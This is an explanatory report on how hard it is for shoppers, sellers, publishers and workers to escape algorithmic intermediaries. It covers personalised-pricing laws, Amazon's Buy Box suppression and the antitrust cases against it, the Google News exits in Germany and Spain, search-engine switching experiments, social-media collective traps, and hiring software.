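Since November 2025, New York has required most businesses that set a price using a customer's personal data to state beside the price, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The notice doesn't give customers a right to the standard price or show them what it is, and it helps them only if they can buy the same thing elsewhere.

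Several governments have since chosen to ban the practice:

| Law | Status | Sellers covered | What it does for a shopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York disclosure law | In force since November 2025 | Most businesses | Informs her |
| Maryland | Enacted April 2026 | Food retailers and delivery services | Bans prices based on personal data |
| Connecticut | Enacted June 2026 | Retailers and delivery services | Bans them |
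| New York One Fair Price Act | Passed by the legislature in June 2026 | Most businesses, but not insurers | Would ban them |

Maryland's ban applies whether a shop collected the data itself or bought them, and it also covers "dynamic pricing", according to Mondaq's guide for businesses, *The Price Isn't Right*. New Jersey's FAIR Act covers rents but does not protect shoppers. In November 2026 the New York City Council voted to ban data-driven pricing, making New York the second American city to do so, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*.

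If prices based on personal data are banned, shoppers don't have to opt out of them. The One Fair Price Act would still let a shop offer discounts based on past purchases to customers who had actively joined its loyalty scheme, provided that it used no other personal data. Shoppers who didn't join would miss those discounts.

Bans also have drawbacks for shoppers. The New York bill would stop shops from sending a customer a discount to persuade her to buy items left in her online basket. WXXI News' *NY lawmakers vote to ban 'surveillance pricing,' but digital price tags survive* (2026) quotes the head of the state's grocery trade group as saying that members would stop offering loyalty schemes because the bill was unclear. Grocers had an interest in saying so, and the attorney general's office expects most schemes to survive.

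Randomised tests like those Instacart described would probably remain legal, since the bill targets prices based on personal data. But the bill defines personal data as anything a business could reasonably link to a specific customer or device. A company that keeps each shopper in the same test group across visits has to recognise her account or phone, and a court might decide that this is a use of personal data.

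When the bill passed, Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of 2026 to act on it. If it becomes law, it may face the same First Amendment objection that stopped part of New York's rent law, because personalised prices also often start as software recommendations. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026) lists the bill among the laws most vulnerable to that objection, though the judge in the rent case called her decision a "close call".

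Legislators removed shoppers' right to sue from the bill before the vote. The attorney general would enforce the bill, with fines of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one. Consumer Reports wants the right to sue restored. Even with that right, a shopper would struggle to prove a case on her own, because she sees only the price the shop shows her.

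## Can a seller do without the platform that ranks it?

Many online shops depend on ranking software because marketplaces such as Amazon use it to decide which of their offers customers see. A shop can leave Amazon and sell on Walmart or eBay, or from its own website. But Amazon's share of American online retail is more than six times Walmart's, so most sellers that left would probably lose a lot of business.

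Reliable figures for that loss are scarce. Researchers have measured the narrower effect on a product when Amazon stops featuring any offer for it. Regulators in the United States and Germany argue that Amazon's pricing rules also make other shops less useful as alternatives. Amazon disputes this, and the main cases are still awaiting trial or appeal.

### How Amazon picks the featured offer

Several sellers often sell the same product on one Amazon page. The Buy Box features one of their offers, and a shopper who presses "Add to Cart" or "Buy Now" buys from that seller. She has to look for the other offers.

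About 98% of Amazon's sales go through the Buy Box, a figure researchers often repeat from the Federal Trade Commission's lawsuit against the company.

Amazon says it chooses the featured offer by price, shipping, customer service, availability and return options. Outside researchers who have compared winning and losing offers agree that price matters most. They also find that offers have an advantage if Amazon sells the goods itself or if the seller pays Amazon to store and deliver them. One of these researchers, Raval, estimated that even an independent seller with a million ratings and perfect feedback faced the equivalent of a 46% price penalty against Amazon's own offers.

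### When the box disappears

Amazon sometimes features no seller and removes the Buy Box, a practice known as Buy Box suppression. A shopper who still wants the product then has to click through to a page called "See All Buying Options". Under its published policy, Amazon monitors prices on and off its site and may remove the box when a price would "harm customer trust".

Gleason, Zhang and Wilson (2026), in *Determinants and Effects of Buy Box Suppression on Amazon*, checked 17,754 products every hour from 13 March to 7 May 2024. They also collected offers for the same products from 59,301 other websites. They chose products whose price or featured seller changed often, and the Buy Box was missing 6.4% of the time in this sample. It was missing 1.5% of the time in the broader group of 103,045 products from which they drew the sample. The lower figure better represents an ordinary product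 sold both on Amazon and elsewhere.

Suppression was also concentrated in a minority of products. Over the eight weeks, 81% of active products never lost the box and 1% never had it. Half of all suppressions ended within six hours, but a few long ones raised the average to 48 hours.

### What sets it off

In the 12 hours before the box vanished, the lowest price on Amazon was typically 6% below the product's average. In the hour when it vanished, the lowest price was 9% above average. Prices on other websites hardly moved. Usually the seller with the cheap offer had either raised her price or withdrawn the offer, perhaps because she had run out of stock.

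Gleason and colleagues then estimated how much each change adds to the chance that a product loses its box in a given hour. Normally that chance is about 0.08%.

| What happens | Added chance of losing the box, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Featured seller leaves and no comparable offer remains | 4.8 |
| Featured seller raises the price by 10% or more | 4.3 |
| Featured seller raises the price by 5–10% | 1.9 |
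| Walmart is cheaper than every offer on Amazon | 0.22 |
| eBay is cheaper than every offer on Amazon | 0.06 |

By these figures, a lower price elsewhere adds much less risk per hour than a change on Amazon itself. But a seller leaves only once, whereas Walmart can stay cheaper for months. Over a week of 168 hours, 0.22 percentage points an hour adds up to about 0.37 extra suppressions, compared with about 0.05 from one departure. This rough estimate assumes that the extra risk stays the same from hour to hour. If Amazon reacts mainly when a price gap first opens, the weekly total would be smaller.

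The study also compares prices by product, not by seller. When Walmart was cheaper, the lower price may have been Walmart's own. So the estimates can't show how often Amazon penalised a seller for her own discount on another site.

### What suppression costs

To estimate the damage, the researchers matched products that lost the box with similar products that kept it. They used only cases in which the featured seller had left and the box was missing for at least 48 hours. After they discarded poor matches, 644 cases remained.

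The products fell quickly in Amazon's search results, even in searches for the product's own name. On a scale where 0 is the top result and 100 means the product isn't on the page, the average position went from about 30 to 48 within an hour, and to about 60 after two days. Search advertisements for the products disappeared within 12 hours, although only 0.2% of the searches had shown one before.

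A product's sales rank, its place in Amazon's list of best sellers for its category, was 12% worse after 48 hours of suppression. A product ranked 50,000th would have slipped to about 56,000th. The rank was only 5% worse after one day, so a longer suppression may well lower it further.

The 98% figure is the share of people who use the box when it is there. If shoppers could buy only through the box, removing it would stop nearly all sales, and the products would have fallen by much more than 12%. Many buyers evidently click through to the other page instead. Some sellers have described their sales collapsing after a suppression, and an average can hide such cases.

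In all 644 cases, the seller who had held the box was already gone, so any loss fell on the remaining sellers. The result is therefore only a rough guide to what a seller would lose if Amazon took the box away because of her prices.

Gleason and colleagues found no effect of suppression on prices at Walmart, eBay or other sites within 48 hours. They warn against reading too much into this, since Amazon had dropped its explicit ban on lower prices elsewhere five years before they collected their data, and the FTC had sued Amazon six months before. Sellers had also lived with Amazon's pricing rules for years. If most of them have learned to charge the same everywhere, few will be caught charging less elsewhere, and a single suppression will not change anyone's prices.

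### Why a discount elsewhere might backfire

The FTC, joined by 18 states and Puerto Rico, alleges that Amazon punishes sellers for offering lower prices on other sites. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) cites an October FTC filing, which states that Amazon's contracts banned such discounts until 2019. The filing also describes a mechanism, in use since 2015, that disqualifies a seller's offer from the Buy Box when Amazon finds a lower price elsewhere. The FTC and the states put the cost to American shoppers at more than $11 billion a year. Amazon says its pricing rules are about customer trust.

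Suppose a seller makes lamps for $11 each and sells them for $30 on Amazon, which takes $9 per lamp in fees. She earns $10 a lamp and sells 1,000 a month. On her own website, her selling costs are $5 a lamp, so at the same price she earns $14 on each of the 40 lamps she sells there a month. Her total monthly profit is $10,560.

If she cut the website price to $26, she would earn $10 a lamp there too. Suppose 300 people then bought from the website, including 100 who would otherwise have used Amazon. She would sell 1,200 lamps in all and earn $12,000, and the website's customers would each save $4.

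If Amazon responds by taking away the Buy Box and she loses more than 144 of her remaining 900 sales there, or 16%, the discount will lose her money. She will then keep the price at $30 on both sites, and shoppers will have no reason to visit her website.

This would make multi-homing, or selling in more than one place, less useful as a way out. The seller would still have two shops, but she couldn't use the cheaper one to draw customers away from the more expensive one. A rival marketplace with lower fees would struggle to attract enough buyers for sellers to rely on it, because its sellers couldn't safely pass the saving on to shoppers.

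How many sellers are in this position depends on how much they would lose without the box and how many customers would follow a discount, and neither number is known for the whole market. Amazon's rule also has a reasonable justification. A shopper who pays $30 and then finds the same lamp from the same seller for $26 may feel cheated, and a shop can fairly decline to recommend an offer it knows to be poor value.

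If the FTC is right, people who have given up Amazon still pay higher prices elsewhere because of its rules. Plaintiffs in a class action in the same federal court in Seattle argue this on behalf of people who bought from independent sellers on Walmart and eBay. PYMNTS's *Amazon Faces Class Action Over Alleged Price Inflation on Walmart, eBay* reports that in October 2026 the judge let part of the case go ahead on behalf of a class of shoppers, and notes that this doesn't establish that Amazon broke the law. Amazon has asked for permission to appeal.

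### The messages California released

California's attorney general sued Amazon in 2022 over its pricing practices, including the Buy Box rule. The state's newer evidence is mostly about vendors, which are brands that sell their goods wholesale to Amazon. Amazon sets the retail prices of those goods, whereas marketplace sellers set their own.

Large retailers often match each other's prices, so a price cut at one can lead another to cut its price too. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Exposes Amazon Price Fixing Scheme Driving Up Costs* (2026) alleges that Amazon and its competitors used their common vendors to end these rounds of price cuts, with one retailer raising its price or stopping sales of the product for a while and the other then matching the higher price.

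In April 2026 California obtained the release of a largely unredacted copy of its court filing. The Attorney General's *Naming Names* (2026) quotes several messages from the filing, including the promise "I am very determined to help you hunt the disrupters in the market". The writer of another message offered to stop supplying a cheaper shop unless its price was fixed by the end of the week. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon’s Alleged Price-Fixing Targets Walmart, Home Depot* (2026) names Levi Strauss among the brands, and Target and the pet-supplies shop Chewy among the other retailers.

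These messages suggest that at least some vendors believed Amazon wanted higher prices at other shops. The attorney general picked them to win a case, and a few quotations can't show how common the practice was. But they are better evidence than a seller's recollection, because the writers had no lawsuit in mind.

Amazon argues in court papers that its agreements with merchants are legal and common in the industry, and that they give shoppers wider choice, better stocking and competitive prices, according to CNA's *California seeks injunction to stop Amazon's alleged stifling of price competition*.

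A brand under this kind of pressure can't escape it by selling through more shops. If the allegation is true, Amazon complains when any of them charges a low price, and the brand has to choose between upsetting Amazon and upsetting the other shop.

### Where the American cases stand

In April 2026 the San Francisco court refused to uphold Amazon's defence of its Buy Box rule without a trial. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Delivers Prime Victory Against Amazon* (2026) described this as a loss for Amazon on every point. PYMNTS (2026) reported more cautiously that the court wanted key factual disputes resolved first. Amazon can still win on those facts at trial.

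The state was less successful when it asked the court in February to stop the alleged price agreements with vendors immediately. Godoy reported in *Un juge devrait rejeter la demande de la Californie* that Judge Ethan Schulman was sceptical at the August hearing because the state relied on evidence from 2023. He denied the request, and Koenig (2026) reports that he criticised it as a "last-minute request" aimed at conduct that the state had not shown to be continuing. MLex's *Calif. AG fails to justify preliminary injunction against Amazon, state judge says* reports that he found the state had not shown that an order was needed to prevent impending harm. He did not rule on whether the earlier conduct was legal.

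The California trial was due to start on 19 January 2027, but a state judge has since called a January start unrealistic, according to Koenig's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* (2026). The FTC's trial is due to open in Seattle on 29 March 2027, before Judge John Chun and without a jury. Chun refused Amazon's request for a later date, according to Koenig's *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial* (2026), so the two trials may overlap.

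The District of Columbia has a similar case, and in August 2025 a judge moved the trial to May 2027 (Dreid, 2025, *Amazon, DC AG Get Antitrust Trial Delayed To May 2027*).

The economists who will testify for the two sides in the FTC's case against Amazon disagreed about the effects of the pricing rules when they briefed Judge Chun on 4 December 2026, according to Riley (2026), in *Amazon Hearing Spotlights Economics Of FTC's Antitrust Suit*.

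### Germany's ban on price caps

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, has gone further than any American court. On 5 February 2026 it banned Amazon from using its existing price controls on independent sellers in Germany, where about 60% of online spending on goods goes through amazon.de.

Linklaters' *Amazon’s price control scheme prohibited*, a law firm's summary, describes how Amazon's software calculates a changing price cap for each product, using offers on its own site and at other shops. The software removes an offer priced far above the cap, treating the price as a mistake. An offer that is merely above the cap stays on the site but can't appear in the Buy Box. The same happens if the price, including delivery, is higher than the lowest price at an outside competitor.

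That last rule compares a price on Amazon with a lower price elsewhere, the same comparison at issue in the FTC's case. If the seller set the lower price herself, she can raise it, and shoppers elsewhere pay more. If another shop set it, she has to cut her price on Amazon or lose the box.

The German authority is mainly concerned with the second situation. It argues that small sellers may have to sell below cost and may be driven off the marketplace. It also argues that other shops have little reason to cut prices if Amazon's site will copy the cut at once, so shoppers never get a reason to leave. In its view, Amazon could keep prices low by charging sellers lower fees.

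Shoppers on Amazon may well gain from the caps in the short run. The authority argues that the harm comes later, when sellers drop out and rival shops stop trying to compete on price. That harm is harder to observe, and the authority does not quantify it in its announcement.

The caps also complicate the American findings. Gleason and colleagues rightly treat a cheap seller's departure as a change on Amazon. But if Amazon's American software works like the German version, the remaining offers may lose the box because their prices are above a cap that depends partly on prices at other shops. Some suppressions that seem to start on Amazon would then also have a cause outside it.

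Under the decision, Amazon may still control prices in exceptional cases such as price gouging, but it can't hide an offer because of price alone, or remove the whole box because every seller charges more than Amazon would like. It must explain how its caps work and tell an affected seller which price triggered the control and what the limit was, which would make the ranking less opaque to sellers.

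The authority also ordered Amazon to hand over about €59 million. The sum is part of Amazon's presumed gain from the conduct, not a fine, and the authority called it a first instalment because the conduct was continuing.

Amazon's head in Germany, Rocco Bräuniger, replied that Amazon would become the only retailer in the country forced to highlight uncompetitive prices, according to news.at's *Deutsches Kartellamt schränkt Amazons Preisvorgaben ein*. Amazon also said it would run its store as usual while it appealed, according to AFP's *Kartellamt* (2026). Germany's Federal Court of Justice will hear the case on 26 January 2027, according to Schebitz's *BGH verhandelt über Preiskontrollen bei Amazon* (2026). Until the court rules, German sellers probably can't count on any change.

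### Does Amazon favour itself?

Economists use the term self-preferencing when a marketplace's owner ranks its own goods above similar ones from other sellers. Gleason and colleagues found that a product was less likely to lose its Buy Box when Amazon was a seller. Hunold and others followed 3,500 products in 2020 and found that none lost the box when Amazon was a seller.

Other studies reviewed by Gleason and colleagues also find that Amazon's offers appear more prominently in search results than comparable offers from other sellers, even after researchers allow for price, ratings and delivery. When Amazon runs out of a product, the "Frequently Bought Together" panel shows that product less often. But outsiders can't see everything that might justify the difference, such as how often customers return each seller's products.

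Shoppers don't necessarily lose from self-preferencing. Lee and Musolff modelled the marketplace and found that it benefited shoppers in the short term and had negligible effects on prices and the arrival of new sellers in the longer term. Lam simulated a marketplace on which Amazon sold nothing itself, and found that independent sellers earned more but prices were higher. These results depend on how well the models predict shoppers' behaviour in a marketplace that doesn't exist, but they are a good reason not to assume that a rule that helps sellers will also help their customers.

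Zhu and Liu studied what happened when Amazon began to sell products that independent sellers already offered, competing with sellers it also ranked. Amazon tended to choose products that were selling well. Its entry increased demand and lowered shipping costs, but it discouraged the existing sellers from staying active.

The preference for goods that Amazon stores and delivers bears more directly on whether a seller can leave. A seller who uses Amazon's warehouses to improve her chances of winning the box will need a new way to deliver her goods if she leaves, which is a switching cost. Gutierrez, another economist in the same review, recommends increasing competition in storage and delivery while keeping the wide choice and fast shipping that shoppers like.

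### Who needs whom?

A seller who already does good business elsewhere has less to lose by leaving Amazon, so the share of sellers who also use other platforms would be a useful measure of dependence. Products are easier to count than sellers. In the sample that Gleason and colleagues followed, 83% of products were on sale at eBay at some point and 55% at Walmart. But the sample included only products available outside Amazon, and the eBay seller was presumably often someone other than the Amazon seller.

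Surveys can ask sellers directly whether they could do without a platform, but many of the published ones come from companies that sell software or advice to Amazon sellers. These companies gain if sellers believe they need help running several shops at once, and they mostly survey their own customers, who may be larger and more ambitious than other sellers. The usual question, whether a seller also uses other platforms, is too crude. A seller who also sells on eBay may still earn 95% of her income on Amazon, so surveys need to ask what share of income comes from each place.

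Amazon depends on its sellers too. Independent sellers made 60% of its American sales in 2023, and they account for about the same share of goods sold on amazon.de. They also pay for advertising, which can help a seller be seen again after slipping down the search results. At the end of August 2026 the FTC and 22 states sued Amazon, alleging that it had overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion by manipulating how it set ad prices, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*.

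This dependence gives a single seller very little power, because Amazon can usually replace her. The average product in the hourly data had 5.7 offers on Amazon at a time. When the featured seller dropped out, the product lost its Buy Box 6% of the time if no comparable offer remained, and under 0.5% of the time if at least one did. Shoppers are unlikely to notice that she has gone if another seller offers the same kettle at a similar price.

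A company that makes its own goods and controls who stocks them is in a stronger position, because Amazon can't easily replace those goods if the company leaves, though some large brands have left and later returned. Sales are probably also spread very unevenly among independent sellers, so a fairly small group of big ones may matter a good deal to Amazon and could put real pressure on it by leaving together. But competitors who agree to boycott a marketplace risk breaking antitrust law, and any seller who stayed would pick up the customers of those who left.

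## What happens to those who leave?

Results varied widely among publishers, retailers and internet users who left an automated intermediary or stopped paying one. Some lost almost nothing, while one large company went back after two weeks. Firms generally did best when customers already knew them by name. Much of the evidence on firms comes from news publishing, because publishers have quarrelled openly with Google and researchers can estimate visits to news sites without the publishers' own data.

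### Axel Springer's two weeks

In 2013 Germany gave publishers the right to charge search engines and news aggregators, which collect links to other sites' stories, for showing more than a headline and a brief excerpt. VG Media, a consortium of more than 200 publishers, sued Google for payment the following year. Google refused, and in October 2014 it announced that it would show longer excerpts and pictures only for publishers that waived payment. It would still link to the others, but with very little text.

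Axel Springer, Germany's biggest news publisher and a member of the consortium, refused a free licence for four of its websites, including that of the newspaper *Die Welt*. Google cut back the listings on 23 October. Axel Springer gave in on 5 November, explaining that traffic had plunged, according to Firstpost's *Germany's top news publisher Axel Springer bows to Google* (2014).

Axel Springer's chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, said that traffic had fallen by nearly 40%, and traffic from Google News by almost 80%. Independent estimates are much lower. In *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, Calzada and Gil (2016) compared daily visits to ten Axel Springer sites with visits to other German news sites, and found a fall of about 7%. The published version gives 8%.

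The figures probably measure different things. Döpfner's 40% may be the drop in visits from Google's search results alone. The German sites in the sample received about 26% of their visits from search engines, so losing 40% of those would cut total visits by about 10%. The researchers also averaged over ten sites, but the company had held out at only four of them, so the average could hide a larger loss there.

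Axel Springer also had a reason to stress the damage. International Business Times reported that the company wanted to document the effects for its legal case against Google, and that Döpfner called the withdrawal "the most successful failure we have ever experienced".

Rivals that had accepted Google's terms still had pictures and full excerpts beside their links, so Axel Springer's stories looked worse on the same page. Any seller who joins a partial boycott of a marketplace faces the same danger. The sixteen sites in the sample that held out, including Axel Springer's ten, showed no statistically significant loss as a group. But the estimate was negative, and two weeks of data from sixteen sites could easily miss a modest loss.

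Something similar had already happened to Belgian publishers. They sued Google in 2006, and the courts barred it from linking to their articles without consent. Soon after an appeal court upheld the ban in 2011, the publishers asked Google to link to them again. Google agreed in December 2012, on condition that they took no further legal action.

In Germany, smaller aggregators suffered more from the law than Google did. The publishers gave a free licence to Google but not to rivals such as GMX, Web.de and T-Online, which cut back or closed their news services.

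### When Google News closed in Spain

Spanish publishers could not go back. Spanish law did not let them waive the fee for excerpts, even if they wanted the traffic. Google said its Spanish news service carried no advertising and could not cover its costs under the law, and closed it on 16 December 2014. Every Spanish news site disappeared from Google News that day but stayed in Google's ordinary search results.

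Calzada and Gil compared 46 Spanish sites with French ones, which kept Google News. Visits to the Spanish sites fell by about 11% relative to the French, with a published range of 8–14%. Without an allowance for different trends in the two countries, the estimate is nearer 20%. The terrorist attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris in January 2015 complicates the comparison because it sharply increased French news reading.

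The loss varied with the kind of site:

| Spanish news sites | Fall in daily visits |
|---|---|
| Higher-ranked half | 8% |
| Lower-ranked half | 13% |
| National and regional | 8% |
| Sports | 17% |
| Catalan-language | 26% |
| Business | No significant change |

Visits from people who typed in a site's address also fell, by about 14%. These visits should have risen if Google News had been drawing readers away from the sites' front pages. Calzada and Gil suggest that seeing a site on Google News had instead reminded people that it existed. The published paper also reports signs that the sites' advertising revenue fell.

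Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, followed readers instead of sites, using browsing records from more than 100,000 people in Spain who used Microsoft products. They matched each Google News user with someone who had never used it but read the same kinds of news after it closed. Any difference in what the two read before the closure should then show the effect of Google News.

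Google News users read about 20% less news after the closure, counting the Google News page itself, and viewed 10% fewer pages on publishers' sites. Most of that loss fell on small publishers. Large publishers saw no significant change in total traffic, because an increase in home page views offset a drop in article views. Readers mostly did not replace breaking news, serious news and stories that their favourite sites covered poorly.

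Athey and colleagues' 10% loss applies only to people who used Google News, while Calzada and Gil's 11% covers visits by everybody, so the two results are not as close as Athey and colleagues suggest. If Google News users did a third of all online news reading, Athey and colleagues' estimate would mean that publishers as a whole lost only about 3%. The two teams therefore agree much better on which publishers lost than on how much they lost.

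Google has since tested how losing news publishers would affect its own business. *Our experiment on the value of European news content* (Liu, 2025) reports that Google removed European news from its results for 1% of users in eight EU countries. These users visited Google slightly less often, and its search advertising revenue did not change measurably.

Google ran this test while negotiating over what it owed publishers, so it had an interest in finding a small effect. The test removed news from only a few people's results for a short time, so it can't show what would happen if Google lost news everywhere for years. Even so, the imbalance between Google and publishers resembles the one between Amazon and a single seller, and it also affects bargaining over AI answers in search.

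### eBay stops paying for advertisements

A firm can also stop buying some of an intermediary's services and keep the rest. In experiments that Blake, Nosko and Tadelis published in 2015, eBay stopped buying Google search advertisements in some cities and kept buying them in others. Advertisements shown to people who searched for eBay by name had no measurable short-term benefit, because without them people clicked the free link to eBay instead.

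Advertisements on other searches brought in new and occasional customers. But most of the money went on clicks by regular customers who would have bought anyway, so on average the advertisements lost money.

eBay's free links ranked high on the page, and a less familiar firm might lose far more. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019), a review of the research, contrasts eBay with Edmunds.com, an American car-buying site whose free links rank lower. Researchers ran the same kind of city-by-city test there, and the review concludes that eBay's result may hold only for firms in a similar position.

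After the eBay results became public, other firms had a good reason to run the same test. Rao and Simonov looked at what online retailers then spent on search advertisements at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Among firms that, like eBay, faced no competing advertisements on searches for their own names, only 11% stopped advertising on those searches. About 72% of the firms could have estimated the effect of their advertising from sharp changes they had already made to it, but the size of that effect did not predict whether they kept advertising.

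Rao and Simonov suggest that managers and owners may want different things. An advertising manager who proves that half the budget is wasted may lose that half. If so, some firms stay with an intermediary because leaving would hurt the manager who decides, though not the firm as a whole.

### Paying people to leave Google

Individuals can also stay because they misjudge the alternative. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in spring 2024 with Americans who searched on a desktop or laptop, recording their searches through a browser extension. The final sample had 1,461 people, about 96% of whom used Google.

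The researchers asked one group which search engine they wanted as their default and showed them how to set it. Only 1.2% of the Google users in this group moved to Bing. The effort of changing a setting therefore did not keep the rest on Google.

They offered other Google users money to switch for two weeks. While the payments lasted, the share of searches that went to Bing depended on the offer:

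| Payment for two weeks | Share of searches on Bing |
|---|---|
| $1 | 31% |
| $10 | 64% |
| $25 | 74% |

The payments stopped after the two weeks, and the researchers asked these people to choose again. Of those who had switched for $10, 33% chose to stay with Bing. Two months after the start, Bing had 22% of searches among everyone offered such a payment, including those who refused it, compared with 2.5% in the group that had only been asked to choose. In an exit survey of people who stayed with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

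Another group was offered $10 to switch to Bing for two days, and 81% accepted. Nobody reminded them to switch back. Two months later, Bing still had 46% of their searches. Some of them preferred it, but 42% of those who answered the exit survey said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much trouble.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that the typical user of Chrome, Google's browser, would need to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, so the exit cost is small for most people. It is larger for a minority, since a quarter of searches stayed on Google even when users were offered $25. In their model, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24% if everyone were attentive, could switch without effort and knew how good both engines were. Google would still be well ahead, because most people prefer it.

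Many Google users underestimate the value of other search engines, which is the "value outside" in the exit-cost formula. They will keep doing so, because only people who leave learn what the alternatives are worth. A screen that asks new users to choose a search engine does little to correct this, adding only 1.3 percentage points to Bing's share in the model. Making Bing the default in every browser would add 39 points but leave the average person $73 a year worse off, because many people who strongly prefer Google would never change the setting back. If browsers started people on Bing and asked them to choose later, Google would lose 15 points and users would be about as well off as before.

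The participants were people who take online surveys for money, so they may accept less money to switch than others would. The experiment did not test phones. Three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft's research arm, one had been a litigation consultant for Google, and Bing supplied data. A person who moves from Google to Bing still sees results ranked by software.

### Collective traps

A person who switches to Bing loses about as much whether or not her friends switch too, but a person who leaves social media loses much more if her friends stay. The best measurement of this difference is Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment with American students, which the opening section used to separate dependence from harm.

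The researchers asked each student how much she would want to be paid to leave TikTok on her own, how much she would want if the other participating students were leaving too, and what a joint departure was worth to her. Real money was at stake, and the procedure gave students nothing to gain by exaggerating. The joint departure would go ahead only if the researchers could recruit two-thirds of the students at her university.

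Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give the final averages, which are slightly smaller than those in the 2023 draft:

| What happens for four weeks | Average for TikTok users |
|---|---|
| She leaves alone | Wants $55 |
| She leaves while other participants are leaving | Wants $39 |
| All participants leave together | Would pay $24 |

When Bursztyn and colleagues included the minority of students who weren't on TikTok, the average amount students would pay to have everyone leave together rose to $43. In the draft, non-users alone would pay $67 to have others leave TikTok and $39 to have them leave Instagram. People who had already opted out were therefore among those who most wanted the platforms gone, a clear case of indirect exposure.

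A little arithmetic shows how a user can want $55 to leave something she would pay to abolish. Call her life without TikTok on campus zero. Being on TikTok with everyone else is worth −$24 to her, since she would pay $24 to end it. Being off it while the others stay must be worth $55 less than that:

−$24 − $55 = −$79

She stays because staying is worth −$24 to her and leaving is worth −$79. This is a collective trap, in which each person uses the product because others do, though many of them would prefer that nobody did. The −$79 is approximate, because the joint departure included only participating students and the rest of the world stayed on TikTok.

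A company can profit by making life worse for people who don't use its product. If TikTok lowered the value of being left out from −$79 to −$99, its users would want $75 to leave instead of $55, though they would be no happier. Bursztyn and colleagues cite Apple's iPhone, which shows messages from people with other phones in green bubbles that some teenagers treat as a mark of shame. The researchers argue that regulators should look first at features like this, whose main effect is to penalise non-users.

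Bursztyn and colleagues report that people who wished the platforms did not exist gave entertainment, information and addiction as reasons for staying, besides the fear of missing out. Only a separate, hypothetical survey covered products other than apps. In it, 44% of people who had bought luxury brands for themselves said they would prefer a world without any, and 91% of iPhone owners said they would prefer Apple to release a new model every two years instead of every year. These answers had no consequences for the respondents, so they are weaker evidence than the TikTok sums.

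Sellers can fall into a similar trap. In the price-war example, both adopt pricing software and both earn less. A rule like the students' two-thirds rule could offer a way out, since nobody has to leave until enough others have agreed to. But antitrust law may forbid competing firms from making such a pact.

### Why some exits were cheap

We can compare five cases in which firms lost or gave up an intermediary's service. The fifth is the Australian petrol chain that left a price-sharing platform.

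| Who left | How customers could still find it | Did rivals leave too? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Springer | Bare links on Google, its own front pages | Only a few | 7–8% fewer visits |
| Larger Spanish news sites | Ordinary search, their own front pages | All of them | 8% fewer visits, or no clear change |
| Smaller Spanish news sites | The same, but fewer readers knew them | All of them | About 13% fewer visits |
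| eBay (advertisements on its own name) | Free links high in the results | No | No measurable loss |
| Australian petrol chain | Stations on the road | No | A third less market share, about 4% more profit |

Large firms usually lose less by leaving, mainly because they tend to be well known. Someone who wants eBay types its name and doesn't need a ranking system to discover it. A small news site or a seller of unbranded kettles depends on customers who weren't looking for it in particular. Intermediaries add most to the sales of such firms, so these firms lose most without them.

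Being well known did not fully protect Axel Springer, though, because its readers could find similar news in better-looking links on the same page. When eBay's advertisement disappeared, its free link was still there, so customers had little reason to go elsewhere. The outcomes differed partly because of how much each company gave up, and partly because of how easily customers could replace what it sold.

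Small Spanish publishers lost visits even though their rivals left Google News at the same time, because people read less news overall. TikTok's users would gain from leaving together, because much of what keeps them there is the disadvantage of being the only one not using it. Leaving together helps when an intermediary mostly moves customers from one firm to another, or harms people who don't use it. When it brings in customers no firm would otherwise have had, the firms can all end up worse off by leaving together.

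The cases are too few to separate these causes properly. They also differ in what counts as a loss, since a lost visit to a news site is worth much less than a lost sale.

### Who is missing from the evidence

A firm that expects leaving to ruin it will stay, so the largest losses from leaving are never observed. The search experiment shows how strong this effect can be, because the researchers varied the payment for switching. Someone who studied only the 1.2% of Google users who moved to Bing without being paid might conclude that people lose nothing by leaving Google. Those who left for $1 were close to indifferent, and higher payments drew people who cared more. Nobody knows how much those who turned down $25 would have valued Bing.

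Publicity probably distorts the record in the other direction. Axel Springer announced its losses because they were useful to it in court, while a firm that leaves and does well has little reason to tell its competitors. Some firms that could leave cheaply, such as the advertisers who ignored eBay's results, never try, so the fact that a firm stays is poor evidence that leaving would hurt it.

The Spanish closure avoids most of these problems because publishers did not choose whether or when to leave. eBay avoided them by comparing cities. No marketplace has published a test in which it removed sellers at random. Buy Box suppression is the nearest substitute, but it leaves the product on sale.

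Results from short exits can also be misleading. Calzada and Gil found that Spanish sites lost about 11% of their visits in the first two weeks and about 18% from the sixth week on. Axel Springer went back after two weeks, so its losses might have grown if it had stayed out longer. But the Spanish data end in May 2015, less than six months after the closure, which may be too soon to tell whether readers eventually returned to the small sites.

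## Can workers avoid automated hiring and pay?

Job applicants can rarely avoid hiring software, because the employer chooses it and most employers use some. Drivers and couriers who find work through an app can stop using it at any time. But the next app will probably set their pay by algorithm too, and people who do the work full-time may have no better job available.

### One vendor, 156 employers

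An employer with thousands of applications for one post can't read them all, so it uses software to sort them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2021 that found over 90% of American employers used such software. Many buy it from the same few vendors. By May 2023, over 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, used software from one vendor, HireVue.

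The researchers obtained records from another vendor, pymetrics, covering about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Each applicant plays 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 of the client's current employees from that of randomly chosen people in its database. The model gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the software recommends those who score above 0.5. On average it did not recommend 41.8% of applicants, and employers were unlikely to consider them further.

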